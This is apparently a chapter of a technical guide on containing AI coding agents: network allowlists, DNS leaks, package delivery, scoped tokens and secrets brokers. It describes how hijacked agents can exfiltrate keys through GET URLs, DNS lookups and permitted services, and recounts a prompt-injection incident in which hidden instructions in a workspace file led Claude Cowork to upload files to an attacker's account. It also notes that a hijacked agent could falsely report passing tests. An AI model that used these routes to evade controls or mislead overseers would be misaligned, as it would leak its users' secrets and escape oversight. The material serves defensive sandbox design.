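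Restricting which HTTP methods an agent can use gives only limited protection against data theft. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that limits Codex's cloud agents to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can carry data in its URL. GitHub gives an example of a single command that steals an SSH key by putting it in the URL of a GET request. The restriction therefore helps only when an attacker can't read the destination's logs.

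Tying an entry to a program also narrows it. In NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, each block of rules pairs destinations with the programs that may contact them, and the proxy looks up which program opened the connection. This can stop a package's install script from contacting the code host directly. It protects less against the agent itself, which can run the permitted program.

### Name lookups

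Programs normally use the domain name system (DNS) to turn a hostname into a numerical address, and the lookup itself can leak data. If the agent looks up a name that begins with a stolen key and ends in the attacker's domain, the query carries the key to the attacker's name server.

GitHub permits lookups only through chosen DNS servers, Google's by default. The agent can't query an attacker's server directly, but a public DNS server normally forwards queries for the attacker's domain to that server, so the key can still reach the attacker. Cloud firewalls can leave a similar gap. Averlon's *The download is only half the attack* notes that Amazon's security groups don't filter traffic to Amazon's own DNS service, so programs can look up names even when the rules deny all other traffic. The strictest mode in Vercel's sandboxes blocks DNS too.

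The sandbox is safest when it makes no DNS lookups. A program in the sandbox gives the hostname to the proxy, which checks it against the allowlist and only then looks up the address. The proxy should also refuse addresses on the company's internal network unless a rule permits them. Otherwise, whoever controls the DNS record of an allowed name could point it at an internal server.

Fixed lists of IP addresses are a poor substitute for hostnames because external services change their addresses, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out. But when a program connects directly to an IP address without looking up a hostname, Docker's sandboxes have no hostname to match and need a rule for the address itself.

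### From no network to open access

| Policy | Tasks it permits | Leaks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Editing and testing with packages already installed | The connection to the model provider, and any service the product reaches by a separate route |
| Allowlist | Most routine work, including installing packages | Every function of every listed service that the rules don't block |
| Allowlist with user approval | The same, plus tasks that turn out to need another site | The same, plus any site a hurried user approves |
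| Open access | Everything, including research on the web | Anything the agent can read, sent anywhere |

The major products differ in their default network access. OpenAI's Codex cloud agents have no internet access once setup is complete. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes a minimum level that still allows the agent to clone repositories and open pull requests. Claude Code's cloud sessions and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent start with an allowlist. On a developer's own machine, Claude Code's sandbox prompts the user about each new domain, and Codex prompts the user before running a command that needs the network. Cursor's cloud agents have internet access by default, according to its *Secrets & Network*. Vercel's sandboxes also start with open access.

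Agent environments set to "no network" can usually still reach some services. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, traffic to GitHub and connected tools bypasses the session's allowlist, so each of those routes needs its own limits.

Asking the user is the most flexible policy, but the user can learn little from a hostname about what the agent will send. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An approval may also be permanent, so a site that the user allowed for one download stays open for every later task. For an agent that runs unattended, the proxy should refuse unknown sites and record them for someone to review later.

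A strict allowlist probably lowers an agent's success rate less than developers fear. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents on 89 terminal tasks under increasingly strict settings. The strictest setting combined an allowlist with read-only system files and tight limits on privileges, and it lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. In the two models for which the paper reports the steps separately, most of the drop came before the allowlist was added. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when it lost administrator rights, and only to 53.9% when the remaining restrictions, including the allowlist, were added. Grok 4.5's fell from 82.0% to 73.0% and then rose slightly to 74.9%, though its costs increased by about half in that last step. These figures can't isolate the allowlist's effect, because each task was attempted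 three times and several restrictions were added together.

### What an allowlist entry grants

Data once left Claude Cowork's sandbox through a domain on its allowlist. Hidden instructions in a workspace file led Claude to upload other files to an Anthropic account that didn't belong to the user. The upload went through Anthropic's API, which Cowork must contact to work, so the proxy allowed it. The proxy checked where the request was going but not whose account it used.

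Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because an attacker can try to use every function reachable at that address. For example, the entry for Anthropic's API had made it possible to upload files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API and rejects any request that doesn't carry that machine's own session token, even though the request is going to an approved address. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, an agent with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. A proxy on the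 host would be safer, and could apply the same rule if it knew which token belonged to which machine.

Many other common allowlist entries grant the same kind of access. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, by the security vendor Formal, lists npm packages and GitHub gists as ways to leak credentials through permitted services, since anyone can open an account and publish there. The default allowlist for Claude Code's cloud sessions has more than 120 entries, including wildcards that cover much of Amazon's and Google's clouds, where any customer can rent storage. The list works well for builds but does little to protect confidential code. Anthropic is stricter with GitHub's API, where a dedicated proxy serves requests only for the repositories attached to the session.

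A service that only delivers files can still give the agent files it shouldn't have. In some of the Go programming tasks in *Avalon-M1*, the agent could download any later version of the repository it was working on from the public Go package server, and that version might contain the finished solution.

An agent that takes over an allowed server can also reach whatever that server can contact, as GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out. There is no general remedy for the misuse of permitted services. In *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues compared eight set-ups for testing coding agents, including their own, and found that none fully prevents it.

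Anthropic also notes that the well-tested parts of its products held up, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. A team is usually better off configuring an established proxy, as GitHub does with Squid, than writing a new one.

### Delivering software packages

Most coding tasks need packages. A malicious package can do harm however the agent gets it, but the delivery method determines what else the agent can do with the network connection.

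The simplest option is live access to a registry through the egress proxy. New versions are available at once, and the team only has to maintain the rules. The proxy should decrypt the traffic and permit only downloads, so the agent can't publish. It should also control which registry the agent uses. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested agents across four harnesses and seven models on setup instructions that pointed to malicious packages. The agents were much better at noticing a suspicious package name than a suspicious source. An agent that trusts the wrong source still can't download from it if the allowlist contains only the chosen registry.

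A caching proxy is a server inside the company that downloads a package the first time someone requests it and keeps a copy for later requests. Somebody has to run and patch the server, which has user accounts, administrative functions and its own internet connection. An agent that takes over the server gains that connection, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

GitLab recommends blocking the administrative and token-renewal functions that downloads never use, and allowing the server to connect only to the registries it serves. It also recommends alerts for unusual traffic, such as a series of requests for packages that don't exist, and securing the server as if it were exposed to the internet. Restricting the server's connections is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it can limit the damage even from a flaw nobody knew about.

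A read-only mirror holds packages that the team copied in advance. If the agent requests a missing package, the request fails and the mirror doesn't contact the internet. Downloads are fast, and a plain file server gives an attacker little to exploit. However, the team has to provide storage, decide what to copy, and wait for the mirror's next update before using a new version. The wait delays security fixes, but it can also protect the team when the newest release turns out to be malicious.

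An agent can also get packages without connecting to a package server. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that OpenAI's agents had no need for a caching proxy. He said an agent should instead ask human operators or other agents outside the sandbox, who then "place the packages in a read-only location". But the agent has to wait for each request, so it might have to stop five times to try five libraries. Human operators who receive many requests are also prone to approval fatigue. If another agent handles the requests, each should contain only a package name and version, because free text could carry a prompt injection to an agent that has internet access.

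Keirstead's argument is convincing for the tests of hacking ability he was discussing. In ordinary development, a team can get much of the benefit by fetching packages before the agent starts. In Codex's cloud, a setup script runs with full internet access, and the agent then works offline by default. Claude Code's cloud service saves the result of a setup script for about seven days if the script finishes within roughly five minutes, so later sessions can skip the installation. Packages can run their own install scripts during setup, so the setup environment shouldn't contain secrets either. The system in *Avalon-M1* switches to the agent's stricter policy and waits for it to take effect before the agent runs its first command.

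### The allowlist for the upgrade

For the library upgrade, the setup script can fetch the new version and its dependencies. The agent may still need a different version of a dependency after a failed test, so it keeps limited access to the registry.

| Destination | What the proxy permits | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API | Requests for model output that carry this session's token; no file uploads | The harness is inside the sandbox and can't work without the model |
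| The team's code host | Reading the project's repository, pushing to it and opening a pull request; no other repositories or public snippets | The agent has to deliver its changes |
| Private package registry | Finding and downloading packages; no publishing, administration or token renewal | A failed test may call for another version |

The proxy refuses all other connections, and the sandbox makes no DNS lookups of its own. The allowlist omits the public registry because the private one supplies the packages, and it omits the staging database because the tests use a temporary one. The developer saves the migration guide in the workspace beforehand, so the agent doesn't need access to the guide's website. The saved guide can still contain a prompt injection, but the agent can't send data to that website.

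The list also leaves out error reporting and feature flags. *Network & Auth Proxy*, the documentation of a small open-source tool, lists both as services Claude Code needs to function. The upgrade doesn't need them, and an error-reporting service is designed to receive data, so it's worth testing whether the agent works without them.

These rules depend on paths and tokens, so they need a proxy that decrypts traffic. As of March 2026, Docker's sandbox network filter restricted domains but didn't inspect the content of the traffic. A team using it could add a second proxy, since Docker's *Architecture* describes experimental support for forwarding web traffic to one. If that is too much work, the team can remove the code host from the list of allowed domains and have the developer push the finished branch from outside the sandbox.

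OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take some trial and error. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can log the requests it would refuse without blocking them, which is useful for a trial run on code that isn't confidential.

A proxy can confirm that a push goes to the right repository, but it may not control what the push changes there. For example, the proxy that handles GitHub traffic for Claude Code's cloud sessions blocks branch deletions but doesn't limit which branches a push can update. Preventing the agent from pushing to the main branch therefore depends on the code host's rules and the token the agent uses.

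## Issuing tokens limited to one task

A code host checks the credential sent with a push to decide whether to accept it. If the agent uses the developer's login, it can push to every repository the developer can, unless the egress proxy blocks it. A capability-scoped token permits only named actions on named resources for a limited time. The code host refuses any other request made with that token, even if the request bypasses the proxy or someone steals the token and uses it from another computer.

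### Permission by identity and by token

Most services authorize a request by checking which account sent it and what that account may do. An agent that logs in as the developer therefore has ambient authority to use all of the developer's permissions, including those left over from old projects.

A token can carry the permission instead. The package registry then checks that the token allows downloads until three o'clock, without considering the developer's other rights. Hardy's capabilities work the same way.

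Many tokens in daily use, such as login cookies and typical API keys, are much cruder. They are secrets that give unconditional authority to anyone who holds them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) calls them pure bearer tokens.

A better token limits the action, such as downloading but not publishing, and the resource, such as one repository. It also expires. Some tokens work only a fixed number of times, so a token for opening a pull request could stop working after the first one. To enforce that limit, the service has to record which tokens it has already accepted.

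A service can also accept a token from only one sandbox. It might check the sender's network address, but all sandboxes behind the same office connection may share one. Requiring a signature from a private key that the agent can use but can't copy is more reliable. Anthropic's Cowork proxy solves the opposite problem. It keeps an attacker's token from working inside the virtual machine but can't stop a stolen token from working elsewhere.

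### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Attenuation lets the holder of a token make a narrower token from it, but never a wider one. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons, which are tokens that work this way. A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key.

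Suppose the registry creates a macaroon for the library upgrade. It picks a secret key, gives the token the identifier "upgrade-17" and computes a first signature, sig0. Each condition then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

```
sig0 = HMAC(key,  "upgrade-17")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "action = download")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "time < 15:00")
sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "sandbox = s42")
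```

The finished token contains the identifier, the three conditions and sig3, but none of the earlier signatures. When the agent requests a package, the registry looks up the key for upgrade-17, repeats the four calculations and compares its result with the sig3 in the token. It also checks that each condition holds for the request. If it can't confirm a condition, it refuses the request.

Suppose a thief copies the token and deletes the third condition to use it on another machine. The registry computes sig2 for a token with only the first two conditions, so the thief has to present sig2. The thief has only sig3, and getting sig2 from it would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output. Deleting the second condition also fails, because the registry would then compute HMAC(sig1, "sandbox = s42"). That doesn't match sig3, and the thief can't compute it without knowing sig1.

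The harness can use sig3 as the key to add another condition without contacting the registry. For example, it could compute HMAC(sig3, "package = X") and give the resulting token to a helper program that needs only that package. Adding "time < 18:00" would not extend the deadline, because the registry requires both time conditions to hold.

Anyone who narrows a macaroon still has the broader original. A macaroon for an untrusted agent must therefore be narrowed outside the sandbox, and only the final version should be passed in.

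A macaroon can also require proof from another service. For example, the registry might accept the token only with a fresh confirmation from the team's task tracker that the upgrade is still in progress. If each confirmation is valid for one minute, closing the task disables the token within about a minute.

López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013) formally studies the cryptography. The practical weakness is that a service needs the secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can forge new ones. A company therefore can't safely share the key with several services so they can all check the same token.

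Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check a token but can't create one, according to *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* (Couprie, 2019). Each block in a Biscuit has a signature that covers its contents and the public key for the next block. The holder can append a block with further checks, but changing or removing a block invalidates the token.

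In Couprie's example, a token allows several operations on three files. The holder appends a block containing a check that permits only reading the first file. The service then accepts that read but refuses a write to the first file and a read of the second, both of which the original token allowed. The block increases the token's size from 249 to 385 bytes.

Biscuit also includes a logic language for writing conditions. A macaroon's condition is basically a string of bytes, and Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) criticizes this because each service has to design its own way to encode and test conditions.

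HMAC is much faster than public-key cryptography. Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 for an RSA signature. A coding agent spends seconds waiting for its model, so neither delay would be noticeable. Adoption is a bigger obstacle. In a talk, Madden (2024) listed the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons. Most teams will have to use whatever tokens their code host and cloud provider offer.

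### What GitHub, AWS and OAuth offer

In common systems, the holder usually has to ask the issuer for a narrower token. On GitHub, a team can register an app with its own permissions and install it on chosen repositories. The app then uses its private key to request an installation token, which expires after one hour. The request can limit the token to a list of up to 500 repositories and a subset of the app's permissions, but it can't give the token more access than the app has. If the request specifies neither repositories nor permissions, the token gets all the app's permissions on every repository where the team has installed it.

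GitHub began changing the format of these tokens in April 2026. The new ones are about 520 characters long, so software built for the old 40-character length may reject them. GitHub (2026) calls the new format stateless, which normally means that a server can check a token without looking it up in a database. Revocation still needs some kind of lookup, so a team that relies on the API call GitHub (2020) introduced for revoking installation tokens should test it with the new format.

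In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can temporarily take on a role, which is a set of permissions. If the program adds a session policy, it has only the permissions that appear in both the role and the policy. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the example of a role that can list, read, write and delete files in a storage bucket. A session policy that permits only listing, reading and writing removes the right to delete. Adding a second bucket to the policy would not grant access to that bucket, because the role has no access to it.

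AWS intersects the session policy with the role's permissions and ignores those of the person who requested the session, so the agent may be able to do more than the developer if the role can. AWS also warns that, for some kinds of account, a permission in a bucket's own policy takes effect even when the session policy doesn't include it. An explicit denial overrides any permission, so the team should add one for actions that must never happen.

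OAuth is the standard behind most "log in with" buttons. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade one token for another. A program sends its existing token to an authorization server and names the services and scopes it wants. The server applies its own policy and returns a new token, which may grant less access than the original.

If a token request names several services, the resulting token grants every requested scope at all of them. For example, if the harness requests "read" and "write" for both the code host and the registry because the agent needs to push code and download packages, the agent can also write to the registry. The harness should request a separate token for each service. The server should also authenticate whoever requests an exchange, because otherwise a thief could exchange one stolen token for several others.

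| Token | What the issuer can limit | Lifetime | Ending it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub App installation token | Repositories and permissions | 1 hour | An API call revokes it |
| AWS role session | Actions and resources | 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which is between 1 and 12 hours; 1 hour by default | A policy denies all the role's sessions that began before a chosen time |
| OAuth exchanged token | Services and scopes | The server decides | Depends on the server |
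| Macaroon or Biscuit | Anything the service can check | The issuer or a holder decides | The service keeps a record of valid or revoked tokens, or requires fresh proof |

The credential lifetimes come from AWS's *AssumeRole* and its comparison of temporary credentials. A program that uses one role to assume another gets credentials that last at most an hour.

### Tokens for the upgrade

Suppose the team's code is on GitHub and its registry keeps packages in an AWS storage bucket. The team registers a GitHub App that can change code and open pull requests, and installs it on the repositories where agents work. For the upgrade, a program outside the sandbox requests a GitHub token for this one repository and an AWS session that can only list and read packages. The model provider issues a third token that works only for this agent session. The agent gets no token for the staging database or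 for deployment.

The benefit is clearest if someone steals the code host token. The developer could instead have given the agent a personal token that works on 40 repositories and lasts 90 days. These numbers are invented, but many developers have a token like this.

| | Personal token | Upgrade token |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 40 | 1 |
| Actions | Reading, pushing, changing settings, deleting repositories | Reading, pushing, opening pull requests |
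| Longest time a thief can use it | 90 days, or 2,160 hours | 1 hour |

Multiplying repositories by hours gives 86,400 for the personal token and 1 for the upgrade token. This exaggerates the improvement, because a thief with a script can copy a repository in seconds. A short lifetime mainly protects against someone who finds the token later, in a log or an old disk image. If an attacker is already waiting for the token, the limits on repositories and actions matter much more than its lifetime.

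### Where scoped tokens fall short

The available scopes are often broader than the task. A GitHub token can be limited to specific repositories and permissions, but not to specific branches, so the team still needs a branch rule on GitHub to protect the main branch. OAuth has the same limitation, because each service defines its own scopes and an agent can't get a narrower one.

Permissions also tend to grow. Each time the agent hits an error, the developer adds a permission, until the task succeeds. Nobody removes the extra permissions afterwards because nothing is visibly broken. Goel acknowledges that narrow scopes can complicate workflows and that someone has to run the system that issues the tokens. On GitHub, the quickest fix is to leave the permissions out of the token request, which gives the agent every permission the app has. Keeping the app's own permissions small helps, as does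 making each addition expire with the task. If three upgrades in a row need the same addition, the team can make it part of the standard token.

GitHub's tokens expire after an hour, so during longer tasks, requests start to fail with an "unauthorized" error unless the token is renewed. A Haskell library on Hackage fetches new tokens in the background, and GitHub's own SDKs also renew them automatically. Renewal requires the app's private key, which can create tokens for every repository where the team has installed the app. If the renewal program runs inside the sandbox, the agent can steal that key, and the one-hour limit offers little protection. The team should also set a time limit for the whole task, so that renewal can't continue indefinitely after the agent gets stuck.

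Longer-lived tokens would avoid the interruptions but make access harder to withdraw. AWS allows employees' sessions to last up to 12 hours for convenience, but notes that this is a problem when someone leaves the company with a session still running. *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that temporary credentials remain valid until they expire. An administrator can make them useless by removing their permissions, which AWS checks at every request, but the change may not take effect for a few minutes.

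Withdrawing access can also interrupt other work. The method in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* denies every session of a role that started before a chosen time. If 20 agents share the role, stopping one this way means the other 19 need new credentials. A team that expects to stop individual agents should give them separate roles. In OAuth, cancelling the developer's original token doesn't necessarily cancel a token the agent received in exchange for it. Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation, so the team should test how its own behaves before an emergency.

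Even a perfectly scoped token permits some harm. The agent can push a back door to its own branch, or copy confidential code into a pull request that more people can read. GitHub would accept both, because the token allows the agent to push code and open pull requests. Any scope narrow enough to prevent this would also prevent the upgrade.

### The agent's own identity or its user's

A team also has to decide whose identity the token carries. If the agent acts as the developer using it, the developer's existing permissions apply, so the agent can access only what the developer can, and no one has to create new accounts. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The service that receives the token can't distinguish the agent from the developer. If someone later finds a malicious change in the repository, the repository's logs won't show which of them made it.

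An agent with its own account is easier to trace and to stop. Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a restricted token that it can revoke without logging out the user. But an agent with its own account can become a confused deputy if it serves many people. Goel describes a company assistant whose credentials reach most of the company's code. An employee with no access to a repository can ask the assistant for that repository's contents.

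Delegation combines the two by using a token that identifies both the user and the agent, so the service can check the rights of each. The service should allow a request only if the developer has the right to make it and the agent's token covers it. For the upgrade, the registry's log would record that the agent downloaded a package on the developer's behalf. Delegation seems best for a coding agent because it limits the agent to the user's permissions and still shows who acted.

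Standards for delegating access to agents are incomplete. OAuth token exchange can record a chain of delegation, but McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent that chain across different kinds of token. Anthropic expects that the eventual solution may combine an agent's own identity with its user's.

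The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each agent a traceable identity, with credentials that expire and that the agent can't pass on. It also mentions the OpenID Foundation's argument that agents should use explicit delegation instead of acting as if they were the user. Some systems create and destroy agents so quickly that giving each a permanent credential is impractical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre is also examining how identification, authentication and authorization should apply to agents, according to the report.

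The report recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity, and adjusting them as the task changes. More access should require explicit authorization. An identity can then serve mainly to record who did what, and an agent that has worked reliably for a year has no more standing access than a new one.

For the upgrade, the team would therefore issue two code host tokens instead of one. The first can only read the repository, which is all the agent needs while it edits and tests. The second, issued once the tests pass, lets the agent push a branch and open a pull request. The agent needs it for perhaps five minutes, but GitHub's tokens last an hour, so the team would revoke it as soon as the pull request exists. If a planted instruction takes effect during testing, the agent will not yet have a token that can push.

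The agent shouldn't decide when to switch to the second token, because a hijacked agent could falsely report that the tests had passed. A program outside the agent's sandbox can run the tests on a copy of the agent's changes, in a fresh sandbox with no tokens, and request the second token only if the tests pass. That program needs access to the app's private key, so the agent must not be able to read the program's files or memory.

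## Keeping secrets outside the sandbox with a broker

Even a narrowly scoped token is worth stealing while it is valid, and an agent that can read a token can copy it. A secrets broker is a service that prevents this by holding the real credentials and using them on the agent's behalf without revealing them.

### Why every program can read the secret

Developers usually give a program its secrets in a configuration file or in environment variables, which are named values such as GITHUB_TOKEN. When one program starts another, the new program normally gets a copy of these variables. If the harness has the registry token in an environment variable, so do the shell, the package manager and the new library's install script. A configuration file is no safer, because any program running under the same account can usually open it.

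GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how a hijacked agent could search a build machine for secrets. It could read configuration files, SSH keys, workflow logs and /proc, a Linux directory that can reveal the environment variables of running programs. It could then publish what it found in an issue or pull request, since the code host is on the allowlist.

A secrets manager stores credentials in encrypted form, but OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a secret is exposed to agent-generated code once it is injected into the environment. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting with an empty or minimal set of credentials and adding only what the task requires. It suggests a broker that provides short-lived tokens on demand. The agent can still copy any token that enters the sandbox, so a stricter broker keeps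 the tokens and sends the requests itself.

### One request through the broker

Suppose the agent runs the package manager to download library X. The package manager's configuration contains a placeholder, a string that fills the place of a token but gives no access to anything. The request goes to the broker, which is often part of the egress proxy. The broker works out which sandbox sent the request and checks the destination, the method and the path against that sandbox's rules. If the request passes, the broker replaces the placeholder and forwards the request:

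```
sandbox to broker:   GET /packages/X   Authorization: Bearer placeholder
broker to registry:  GET /packages/X   Authorization: Bearer (real token)
```

When the registry replies, the broker removes any secret from the reply and passes the rest to the package manager.

Some brokers give the sandbox a local credential instead of a placeholder. The broker uses this credential to verify which session sent a request, but the code host or registry would reject it. Neither method distinguishes the agent from other programs in the same sandbox. GitHub warns that the proxy holding its agents' model credentials doesn't authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so a malicious install script there could use the model at the team's expense.

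### The Git proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions

Anthropic uses a broker for GitHub in Claude Code on the web. As Anthropic described it in October 2025, the Git program in the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a credential made for this purpose. The proxy verifies the credential, checks that any push goes only to the configured branch, attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the push. The real token stays encrypted on Anthropic's servers.

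The proxy can check the branch because a push begins with a list of the branches and tags it would change. Each entry gives the name, the commit it points to now and the commit it should point to afterwards. For the library upgrade, the list should contain only the agent's own branch. The proxy can refuse any other push before it reaches the code host.

Anthropic's current documentation describes a weaker check. The proxy still rejects tags and branch deletions, but it relies on GitHub's protection rules to limit which branches the agent can push to. Anthropic notes that if the user's connected GitHub access can bypass a rule, that rule won't stop the session's push. If the developer is an administrator who is exempt from the main branch's protection rule, the agent may be exempt too. The team should remove the exemption or connect an account that doesn't have one.

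The same proxy handles calls to GitHub's API. GitHub's command-line tool, gh, gets the placeholder "proxy-injected" instead of a token, and the proxy substitutes the real credential in outgoing requests. The proxy blocks all requests to GitHub's GraphQL API, where every operation goes to the same address and only the request body shows whether it reads or changes something. This breaks common commands such as "gh pr", so the agent has to use GitHub's REST API instead. A developer can set a personal GitHub token as an environment variable, but that token then enters the sandbox unchanged, and GraphQL remains blocked.

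For other services, a user can store a key as what Anthropic calls a network secret. A proxy adds the key to requests for chosen hosts after the requests leave the virtual machine. Storing a key this way also opens network access to those hosts, even if the session's network setting would block them. Every session in the same environment can use the key, no matter who started the session. The service must accept connections from the internet, which rules out a package registry that only the office network can reach.

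### How other products handle secrets

Docker Sandboxes puts the broker on the developer's machine. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the host proxy looks up the key for the requested service and overwrites the login header. Docker Sandboxes stores the keys in the operating system's keychain, or in an ordinary file with restricted permissions on Linux machines that have no keychain. A stored service key is available to all new sandboxes unless the developer limits it to one.

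In Docker's GitHub example, the host gets the credential by running `gh auth token`, which prints the developer's own GitHub token. The agent never sees this token, but it can use whatever access the token gives, perhaps to dozens of repositories. A broker doesn't narrow a token's access, so teams should give the broker the same scoped tokens they would otherwise have given the agent.

SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM tool for the Mac, also runs its credential proxy on the host. It reads Claude's login from the macOS Keychain after the user approves access by entering a password. If the user first logs in from inside the sandbox, the credentials stay there briefly before SideKernel moves them to the Keychain and deletes the sandbox copy. The sandbox and the host share one login, so the user can't revoke the sandbox's access separately. Prasakis left support for other secrets to future work,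 so a registry token would still have to enter the sandbox.

Codex's cloud service makes secrets available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Ordinary environment variables remain readable throughout the task. Removing secrets after setup works well for installing private packages, provided the setup script leaves no copies behind. In an example from Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Environments* (2026), the script passes a registry token to npm's configuration command, which writes the token to a file. The script should delete that file before it finishes.

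Setup-only secrets don't suit a program that needs a key while it runs. *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes Python code that calls several language models and needs their keys for as long as the container runs. An environment variable would work, but the agent could read it. OpenAI offers vault credentials for agents that developers build on its hosted platform, and these keep the real values outside the sandbox.

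GitHub's agent workflows run the agent in one container, keep the model provider's token in a proxy in a second, and keep the credentials for connected tools in a gateway in a third. The agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes. Separate jobs with write permission apply the proposals after the agent has finished and other software has checked them. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) defines the rules for these proposals and was still a working draft in October 2026.

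GitHub's design gives the agent the machine's compilers and other tools by mounting the machine's whole file system read-only and covering selected folders with empty ones. This protects secrets only if the list of covered folders is complete, because the agent can read a secret left in any other folder without going through the proxy or the gateway.

### Stealing a secret and misusing it

A thief who copies a token can use it from any computer until it expires, and those requests bypass the broker. An agent that misuses a broker can make only the requests the broker allows, and only until the team cuts off the sandbox's access. The broker can also log each request.

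Within those limits, the broker can become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, because it uses the team's authority to act on the agent's instructions. With a broker in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude would have had no file of cloud credentials to send. But the attacker could instead have prompted Claude to copy the company's cloud storage, and a broker that checked only the destination would have added the credentials to each request.

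Stricter rules leave less room for this. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a proxy that allows GET requests to GitHub's API, so the agent can read. If the agent tries to save a file with a PUT request, the proxy blocks it and logs the method and full path. GitHub's workflows can also limit the number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run.

| Check | Rule for the upgrade | Harmful request that still passes |
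|---|---|---|
| Method | Only GET requests to the registry | Downloading a confidential package the task doesn't need |
| Path | Only this project's repository | Pushing a back door to this repository |
| Branch | Only the agent's own branch | Adding a script that the build system will run |
| Amount | One pull request | Putting confidential text in that pull request |
| Rate | A fixed number of downloads per minute | Copying the whole registry slowly |

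Some harmful requests pass every check because their effect depends on another system. Claude Code can reply to review comments on a pull request under the user's GitHub account. Some teams use tools such as Atlantis, which can change servers and networks when someone writes a command in a comment. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* warns that Claude's replies can trigger such tools. To the broker, such a reply would look like an ordinary comment on the right pull request. The broker could search comments for known commands, but it would need a complete list for every tool the team has connected. It is safer to configure those tools to ignore the agent's comments, which requires the agent to have an identity separate from the user's.

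The logs may not help afterwards either. Anthropic points out that when a prompt injection has led an agent to leak data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". The team should keep the agent's prompts and tool calls alongside the broker's log so it can investigate why the agent made the call.

### Practical difficulties

A broker that changes a request has to decrypt it first. Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* notes that Docker decrypts traffic to the hosts for which it adds credentials. Decryption fails when a program uses certificate pinning, which means it accepts only a particular certificate. GitHub avoids this problem for model traffic by configuring the agent to send that traffic to the proxy's own address, so the proxy doesn't have to imitate another site. This works only for programs that let users configure the address they connect to. Some programs ignore proxy settings.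 Docker routes their traffic through a second proxy, but that one doesn't add credentials for AI services.

Database connections often don't use web requests. A program connecting to PostgreSQL, for example, typically proves that it knows the password by answering a challenge, so the traffic contains no password for the broker to replace. Instead, the broker has to log in to the database and relay the program's queries. Rules for queries are also hard to write, because a short piece of SQL can call a function that changes many tables. The database's own permissions are a better way to limit what queries can do.

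Signed requests cause a similar problem. A program that calls AWS uses its secret key to compute a signature over parts of the request. If it has only a placeholder key, the signature is wrong, and swapping in the real key afterwards doesn't correct it. The broker has to remove the signature and sign the request again, so it needs code for each signing method the team uses.

Replies can bring secrets back into the sandbox. A login service returns new tokens, and a debugging page may repeat the headers it received. When Docker manages a login on the host, it masks the tokens in the reply, but an agent's configuration can turn this off. With Docker's experimental custom secrets, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret wherever it appears in a request to a chosen host. If that host stores text, the agent might write the placeholder into a document and read back the secret. Replacing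 the placeholder only in the login header prevents this.

Secrets also end up in logs. GitHub's workflows scan their files before uploading them and mask all but the first three characters of each known secret. The scan looks for the exact value, so it catches accidental leaks but would miss a secret the agent had reversed or encoded. A broker can keep secrets out of its own logs by recording each request as it arrived, with the placeholder still in it.

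The broker is a valuable target because it gathers secrets that were previously in several places, and a flaw in it could expose them all at once. It also has to process requests from the untrusted agent. Running a separate broker for each session, with only that task's short-lived tokens, limits the damage. The broker must also run outside the sandbox, or an agent with administrator rights could read its memory.

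### The risk in custom components

Solving most of these difficulties requires custom code, which was the weak point in Anthropic's products. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held, but some of the software Anthropic had built around them failed. For example, an allowlist proxy let files leave Cowork, and start-up code ran a repository's commands before the user had agreed. Anthropic attributes the difference to the years of hostile testing behind the standard components.

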